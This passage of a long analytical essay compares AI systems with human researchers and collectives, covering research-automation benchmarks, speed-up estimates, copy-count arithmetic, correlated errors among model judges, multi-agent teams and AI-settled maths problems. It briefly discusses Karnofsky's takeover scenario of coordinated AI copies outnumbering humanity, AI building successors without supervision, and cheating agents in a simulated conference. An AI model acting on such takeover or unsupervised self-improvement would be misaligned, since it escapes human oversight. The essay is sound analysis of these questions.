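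Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They used an AI model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. They also found none among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this result doesn't prove that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to do so. The experts were clearly better at judging evidence. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

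### Tasks without one

Researchers spend much of their time on problems that have no set rules for scoring an answer. Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in such work, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, drawn from work sessions between January and March 2026. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

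This test compared the models with one researcher at a moment when that researcher was making a mistake. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it also checked 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten is a mistake, a model that does better on 64% of those and 20% of the rest would have the better idea about 24% of the time overall. That could make it a useful adviser to a researcher who can tell which suggestions are good, but a poor replacement for that researcher.

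Whole projects are a harder test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" that summer. In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent gets the central question from a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

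They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference: one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one about detecting when tables of data have drifted from what a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each paper's research question, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

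The agent did all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired its own computing environment when that broke. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors. But it failed to judge what the experiments were worth. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried a handful of signals that didn't work, then wrote a paper concluding that no such signal could help, which one grader called "a huge leap".

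The agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which saw only the paper itself and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never started again. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it also managed its budget badly, spending all of it in about two days, and made most of the same mistakes.

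Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a tiny sample, and that the graders knew an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias can't explain everything, since both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which the agent had been told about. A better reason for caution is that the models are no longer the newest. The original authors also had months and much more computing power, but the agent stopped early with money left over, so it probably would not have done much with more of either.

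This test comes closer than the others to comparing the agents with a group of humans, because seven people wrote one of the original papers and four wrote the other. But the agents had to meet a conference's standard, not outdo those teams.

Opus 4.8 failed both shadow evaluations but scored 0.84 on TasteVal, meaning it needed only about a fifth more computing time than the best expert. Feedback may explain the difference, since TasteVal supplies a score after each experiment and the NeurIPS questions don't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rules on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts it was measured against had kept their scores. Still, both studies suggest that current models do much better when they have a clear measure of success.

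Anthropic argues in response that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI systems could speed up most AI research while people still chose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

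### From successful tasks to faster progress

OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

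No human attempted the same tasks for comparison. The hours are estimates of how long one person would take, so the figures show how often a researcher can hand over a task of that size and get it back finished. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase since March may be partly due to that change and not only to better agents.

The time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long people spend explaining tasks and checking the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent takes half an hour of explaining and checking. If the agent fails, the person has to do the whole task. At a success rate of 46%, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2.1 hours, which is 29% less time than doing the task without the agent.

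| Agent's success rate | Person's average time | Speed-up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6 times |

At a 25% success rate, the agent is hardly worth using. Even a perfect agent gives at most a sixfold speed-up, because the person still has to explain the task and check the result. The real speed-up is larger than these estimates if the person can use part of a failed attempt, and smaller if failures are hard to spot. Partial help is common in practice. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

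The same arithmetic applies to a whole project, as in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI systems make 90 days of a 100-day project instant and the other 10 continue at human pace, the project becomes ten times as fast and can't get any faster. If they did their part ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would take 9 + 10 days and be only about five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

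1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast.

Automating 95% of the work instead of 90% raises the speedup limit from 10 to 20, and automating 99% raises it to 100. Progress could therefore look modest for a long time and then speed up sharply as the last human steps are automated. In this formula, *p* is a share of the project's time, including time spent waiting for experiments, not of its code.

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for code and experiments. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in 2026, but they also had much more computing power.

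By an outside estimate, the pace of Anthropic's model improvement has grown much less than its code output per engineer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent working at the company with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic thus had roughly eight times as much code per engineer, four times as much output by its staff's own estimate, and models that improved about twice as fast. The three figures come from different months and use different starting points, but their order is what we would expect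 from Amdahl's law.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and that other changes caused the rest. If so, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, so AI multiplied the rate by about 1.7.

METR based its conclusion mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from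 one of the indicators in the private version. Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 isn't scientifically meaningful, and "about two" would have been more informative to the public.

### A laboratory without its people

The human side differs from one measurement to the next.

| Measurement | AI side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged (Anthropic) | Engineers with Claude | The company's engineers in 2024 |
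| Training speed (Anthropic) | One model | One skilled person, for four to eight hours |
| Next research step (Anthropic) | One model | One researcher, after a wrong turn |
| Supervision project (Anthropic) | A team of agents | Two researchers, for about a week |
| Tasks completed unaided (OpenAI) | Agents | An estimate of one person's time |
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | One model with an AI coder | The best of about three experts, with the same coder |
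| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | One agent and its helpers | The standard of a leading conference |
| Rate of progress (METR) | The whole laboratory, people included | The same laboratory earlier |

Only METR's row covers a whole laboratory, and both sides of its comparison include the laboratory's people. Nobody has published the comparison the collective standard needs, which is between the progress a laboratory's AI systems would make without its people and the progress its people would make without those systems.

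A laboratory could in principle run the experiment by giving its AI systems and its human staff equal computing power and the same few months to produce a better model. The AI systems would choose their own research directions, with no human to correct them. The staff would use only the tools available at a stated earlier date. If the AI systems produced the better model, they would have passed the collective standard for one group, at one kind of work. Chipmakers and power companies would supply both sides, so the result wouldn't show that AI could also do those companies' work.

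One figure from OpenAI's November report comes close to answering the other half of the question, which is how much worse people would do without AI. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher in a survey about a hypothetical choice would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That matches the figure derived from METR's estimates for Anthropic, but the match is partly luck, since one number is a guess about staffing and the other concerns the pace of model improvement. A 1.7-fold boost to people is also very weak evidence of what the agents would do with nobody to direct them.

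The nearest evidence on AI working alone is much smaller in scale. In Anthropic's supervision project, agents beat two people after others had chosen the problem and the scoring. In the shadow evaluations, agents tried to carry out a whole project and produced papers that experts rejected. Kirgis and colleagues also mention OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. This is closer to building a successor, but GPT-5.6 Sol was helping people, and the model it helped train was smaller than itself. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

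Laboratories have good reasons not to run the full experiment. It would use computing power they want for their next product, and it would mean letting AI systems build a more capable AI system without supervision, which OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to do safely. A trial with small models would use less computing power and be less dangerous. But experiments on small models are quick and produce clear scores, so AI systems would probably do better in the trial than with frontier models.

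## Counting copies: whether many AI systems amount to a rival collective

A laboratory that has trained one AI system can run many copies of it. This is the strongest reply to people who treat the human collective as the real benchmark. Once a system beats every individual, a million copies of it amount to a million workers, each better than any person. The human collective then has to compete with an artificial collective rather than a single machine.

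A human group can outdo its best member by cooperating, by having more total working time, or by holding knowledge that no one person has. Copying an AI system clearly adds working time, but it doesn't by itself add knowledge, since a million copies of a system that has never seen TSMC's factory records all lack those records. Experiments on whether copies cooperate well enough to make up for this have had mixed results so far.

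### How many copies there could be

Holden Karnofsky set out the arithmetic in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. It starts from the fact that training a system takes far more computation than running it. He assumes a system that takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation that went into training could then run the system for

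10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. The developer could spend this on 300 million copies that each work for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky assumes only that each copy can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. His argument doesn't require a system that meets the individual standard, because the copies could win by outnumbering people.

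In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumes a stronger system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and, to show why it would worry a national security adviser, asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses. Even one million copies would supply as much thinking time as 10 to 100 million people. But a defender of the collective benchmark would dispute another part of Amodei's definition, that the copies can work together as human colleagues would.

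Both writers describe future systems. For an existing one, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's computers could match the output of 7 million human workers. Their 90% interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI explains why the range is so wide. GPT-5 generated perhaps 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, eight hours of thought comes to about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, its daily output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. The estimate of 7 million combines the two methods and covers only tasks that AI systems could already do.

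According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents grew at the same rate, its 7 million workers would have grown to about 32 million by late 2026.

The same numbers give a rough figure for the whole world. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, so each H100 did the work of about 15 people. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If all of them had run GPT-5 as efficiently, they would have matched about 220 million workers, and another year of 4.6-fold growth would bring the total to about a billion. This estimate is generous because it leaves no chips for training or experiments. Actual use is probably much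 lower. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, put the worldwide number at only 6.8 million early in the year, based partly on the number that customers' spending could pay for.

Falling prices also support the copying argument. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company with a fixed budget can therefore run about 13 times as many copies of an equally good system a year later, though it may prefer fewer copies of a better one.

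Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence refers to tens of thousands of experts. If there were 30,000 of them, they would put in 300,000 person-years over ten years. Seven million digital workers would put in the same amount of time in about two weeks, and 400,000 would take nine months. On tasks that AI systems can do, humans no longer have the advantage in total working time.

### What copies can do that colleagues can't

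Genewein and colleagues write that digital systems have six advantages that grow with computing power. These systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in memory, move between computers, copy themselves exactly, and share experience.

Because AI systems can be copied exactly, an operator can train one specialist, start thousands of copies when there is work for them, and stop them afterwards without losing anything, whereas human organisations have to recruit and train each specialist separately. Identical copies can also pool what they learn more directly than people can. Each copy calculates how its own experience should change the network's internal settings, and the operator averages those changes and applies the result to every copy.

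Fast communication might also simplify management. Large human organisations need several layers of managers because no director can talk to 50,000 employees. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could come close to doing so, reducing the delay and distortion that each layer adds.

They also caution that studying a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones, because the record doesn't show what would have happened if that person had chosen differently. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication has helped people by forcing them to form compact ideas of the world and of one another. Machines that can exchange everything may have less need to form such ideas. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our ideas anyway, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

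Most of these advantages are still possibilities. A language model's weights are usually fixed once training ends, so copies working today have to share what they find mainly through notes, files and messages.

### Why a million votes can count as three

Copies of one system also share its mistakes. If a thousand copies vote on an answer, the vote removes errors that only a few of them make, but not errors that come from something they all learned.

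A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* judges answer the same question, each is right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. (This *ρ* has nothing to do with the one that measured how easily labour can replace computing power.) *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of judges who are right:

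*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For independent judges, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is just *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To find how many independent judges would be as reliable as the correlated ones, set *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*_eff equal to the expression above. The result is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

| *ρ* | 10 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as | 1,000,000 judges count as |
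|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between copies, going from a thousand copies to a million makes no noticeable difference. Exact copies that get the same input and use no randomness have a correlation of 1, so any number of them count as one.

Researchers have measured *ρ* mostly for panels of different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, to check labels for products sold online. *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 models score the quality of written answers.

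| Panel | Average correlation | Judges count as | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 21 judges (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 13 judges (*RoPoLL*) | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

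Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. These judgements had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, but pairs of both kinds accepted the same false claim about equally often. With one method of reading the models, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across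 them. With another, it was slightly higher across families.

The errors of copies of a single model are probably more correlated than those of any of these panels, since the copies share all of their training. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. This is a serious problem for self-improvement, because a laboratory that asks a thousand copies of a model whether a proposed change would improve its successor may learn little more than it would from asking one.

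People share mistakes too. If 30,000 experts learned from the same textbooks, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors would make them count as just ten independent judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people counts as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. But that study treated the majority choice of 100 people as the correct answer, so it couldn't detect mistakes that most people made. The comparison therefore favors people. A fairer one would use questions whose answers don't depend on human opinion.

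A panel can still be useful when its members share errors. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its 21 judges, although together they were equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

### Dividing the work instead of voting

The formula describes many judges answering one question. Most large organisations instead give different people different jobs, and the results add up even if everyone has the same weaknesses.

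Suppose a thousand copies each translate one page of a long document, and each has a 5% chance of making a serious error. Whatever the correlation between their errors, they finish a thousand pages, of which 50 are bad on average. If the errors are independent, a document will usually have between about 36 and 64 bad pages. At *ρ* = 0.3, many documents will have few bad pages and some will have hundreds, because a phrase that misleads one copy misleads the others. An organisation made of copies would therefore produce as much as one made of equally good but varied workers, but its failures would be larger and rarer.

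The parallel exponent, *λ*, can stay close to 1 when copies divide the labour, but when they vote it falls towards 0 after the first few judges. The million copies could therefore still do the work of a million translators, even though they count as only 3.3 voters.

Searching for something that is easy to recognise lies between the two. If a computer can check each proposed proof, only one attempt has to succeed. A system with a 0.1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. But more attempts don't help if the solution needs an idea that the system can't produce.

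*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a group of models could gain from a way to check their answers. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that the group produces the right answer, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models' answers recovers it.

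That conclusion is too generous to the collective. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people choosing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, finds that the question format has this effect. When the models could choose from a list, almost every question in one set of difficult science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that no model got right, so no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those.

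Most research mixes these kinds of work. Experiments are easy to divide among copies, and finding a proof benefits from many attempts. Copies add least to deciding which result to believe or which direction to pursue, because this is closer to voting. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations also did worst at these decisions.

### Experiments on teams of agents

Real teams also have to coordinate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations, using models from three developers and four sets of tasks. They gave teams and single agents the same token budget so that a team couldn't win simply by doing more work.

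The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Messages and hand-overs used up tokens that a single agent could have used for reasoning. Adding agents also helped little or hurt once a single agent could do about 45% of a task.

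Anthropic reported a larger gain in 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent that delegated searches to several others scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own research test. But teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. In a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. The gain still counts if the aim is to outdo a human group, but it doesn't show that the agents achieved more together than they would have separately.

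Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of identical language models can achieve this. Human groups gain from having more workers and from having members who know different things. Copies add workers, but giving them different instructions only makes them behave differently. It doesn't give any of them knowledge that the others lack.

Teams can fail even when each member is able to do the job. At the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, honest agents had no way to stop the cheats, which suggests that artificial organisations may need institutions as human ones do. But once an institution works for software, a company can copy it as easily as it copies the agents. The company would have to work out a good set of rules only once, whereas people have to set up each new hospital or laboratory and train its staff.

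Copies may also have different employers, so counting all the world's AI workers overstates the size of any one rival to humanity. If a million copies work for a million competing firms, they are part of the human economy, and much of their effort goes into outdoing one another. The copying argument is strongest when one organisation runs the copies for one purpose, or when the copies coordinate regardless of who employs them, as in the scenario that worries Karnofsky.

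### Knowledge that builds up over generations

Human groups also inherit what earlier generations learned. To match this, later AI systems would have to do better because of what earlier systems found out, not only because people gave them more data or computing power.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with small AI agents that learned by trial and error on tasks such as remembering a sequence and finding a short route between several points. Each new generation could learn from the behaviour of the previous one but also had to explore by itself. Agents that balanced the two improved over the generations and ended up better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is real accumulation, though on simple tasks with clear scores.

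Language models can also pass on habits of cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a game in which giving to others made the group richer but cost the giver. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers could see their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative over the generations, but groups of GPT-4o agents didn't. Those models are old, and the experiment concerned norms rather than technical knowledge, but it does show that two systems of similar ability can form very different societies.

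Henrich's model of net-makers suggests that perfect copying would keep skill the same forever. Exact copies lose nothing, so *α*, the loss from imperfect copying, is 0. They don't vary either, so *β*, the spread of skill, is also 0. To make progress, the copies have to try different things, and someone has to identify the best result.

If they do, *α* can stay at 0 while *β* is positive, and every generation would improve by *β*(*ε* + ln *N*). That is 14.4*β* for a million copies and 7.5*β* for a thousand, so a thousand times as many copies wouldn't quite double the rate of progress. Shorter generations would help more, since people need decades to train their successors, but an AI system could pass on a useful discovery within minutes.

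Selecting which output to train on is essential. Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output stopped improving and even got worse. Genewein and colleagues, who cite this work, expect better results when a system spends extra computation on improving or checking its output before the next system trains on it. The supply of good knowledge would then depend on how well the output is checked.

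Genewein and colleagues also discuss a deeper obstacle, which they call the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mostly from ideas that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. They think it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on just as much text as now, but text containing only the science known before Newton. If they are right, a million copies of a model would all have the same limit.

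The thought experiment is less decisive than it sounds, because no individual person could have got from Newton to Einstein either. Humanity needed more than two centuries of new instruments and observations to do it. A fair comparison would be between humanity and a large group of copies with laboratories, a way of keeping its best ideas, and a comparable amount of time. Nobody has run such an experiment. Genewein and colleagues themselves accept that a collective might get past a barrier that stops each of its members.

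### A society of people and machines

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a research team at Google, expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They reject the idea that people and AI will compete as two separate collectives. An agent might make copies of itself to work on parts of a problem, and a copy that got stuck might start a group of its own. People would have roles throughout, and institutions such as courts and markets would keep both people and agents in check.

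Their main experimental evidence comes from an earlier study, which some of them worked on, of models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1. The written reasoning often resembled a conversation between speakers with different views who questioned and corrected one another. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate on hard problems, which suggests that it contributes to their success. The pattern also became more common when developers rewarded models only for correct answers, without asking for any debate.

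This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weak evidence that people will remain part of the process, because the whole debate took place inside one model. A critic could argue that the same result suggests a single system can reproduce one of the benefits of a group.

Evans and colleagues also argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation, not from better individual brains. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding the economy they served.

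The history supports Evans and colleagues' claim that organisation matters. It is weaker evidence about who will belong to the next organisation, because only people could join earlier ones. Evans and colleagues don't compare groups of people and AI systems with groups made only of AI systems, and the result of that comparison may change as the systems improve, as it did in chess.

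## Reading results on problems that no human had solved

A famous open problem is a test that everyone has failed so far. An AI system that solves one has beaten the best individual on that test, and the judge doesn't have to identify that person, because anyone in the world could have tried. The research community has failed the same test, so the result also seems to count towards the collective standard. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, some almost alone and some with a lot of human help.

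### Five problems settled between May and December

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive *δ*, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1 + *δ*) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this by constructing arrangements that exceed the limit for one fixed *δ*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014, according to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026). At that value, *n* must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^21 to double the average number of points one unit from a given point, but any fixed positive *δ* refutes the conjecture.

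Phong Ngo's *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, had asked the model whether Erdős was right. The model produced the counterexample, and outside mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked it. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt calls it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI that I find exciting in itself".

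The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a search with Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), writes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Verifying it only requires calculating the determinant and checking that two different points land in the same place, which no map can undo.

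The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 in this case.

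Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested linking a standard construction, the theta lift, into a chain √*X* steps long, where *X* is the length of the sum over primes. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

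In early December, AI systems settled two more problems within three days. One was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Michael Freedman had shown in 1982 that any space with the basic features of a four-dimensional sphere can be matched with it continuously, point by point. The smooth conjecture says that the match can also be made without kinks in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which is smooth although its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. An internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres that have a continuous match with the ordinary sphere but no smooth one. Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. That formal proof does not cover the model's further results,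 including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

The other was the invariant subspace problem. With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, a linear transformation always maps some line into itself, which lets mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. For decades nobody knew whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, the usual infinite-dimensional setting. A five-page paper by an internal Claude model shows that it doesn't, by constructing a transformation that maps no smaller nonzero closed subspace into itself. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the formal version and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted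 it.

| Problem | Open since | Answer | What people did | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | Conjecture false | Asked the model | Outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False in three or more dimensions | Worked with the model | Direct calculation |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | Chose the approach and directed the work | Lean |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | At least 1982 | False | Had developed the theory behind one of the proofs | Lean, for one sphere |
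| Invariant subspace problem | Mid-20th century | False in Hilbert space | Confirmed the argument and improved the presentation | Lean |

Four of the five answers are counterexamples. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need insights that mathematicians can use elsewhere. But finding the right object isn't always enough to establish a counterexample. Showing that a sphere is exotic, for example, takes a great deal of theory, because one has to rule out every possible smooth match with the ordinary sphere.

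### Sixty hours against two years

HAWK, a method for digital signatures, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. It had passed two years of review by experts assigned to look for flaws, whereas mathematicians could ignore Erdős's question for years at a time. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. If forging a signature had taken 2^128 steps, for example, it would now take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

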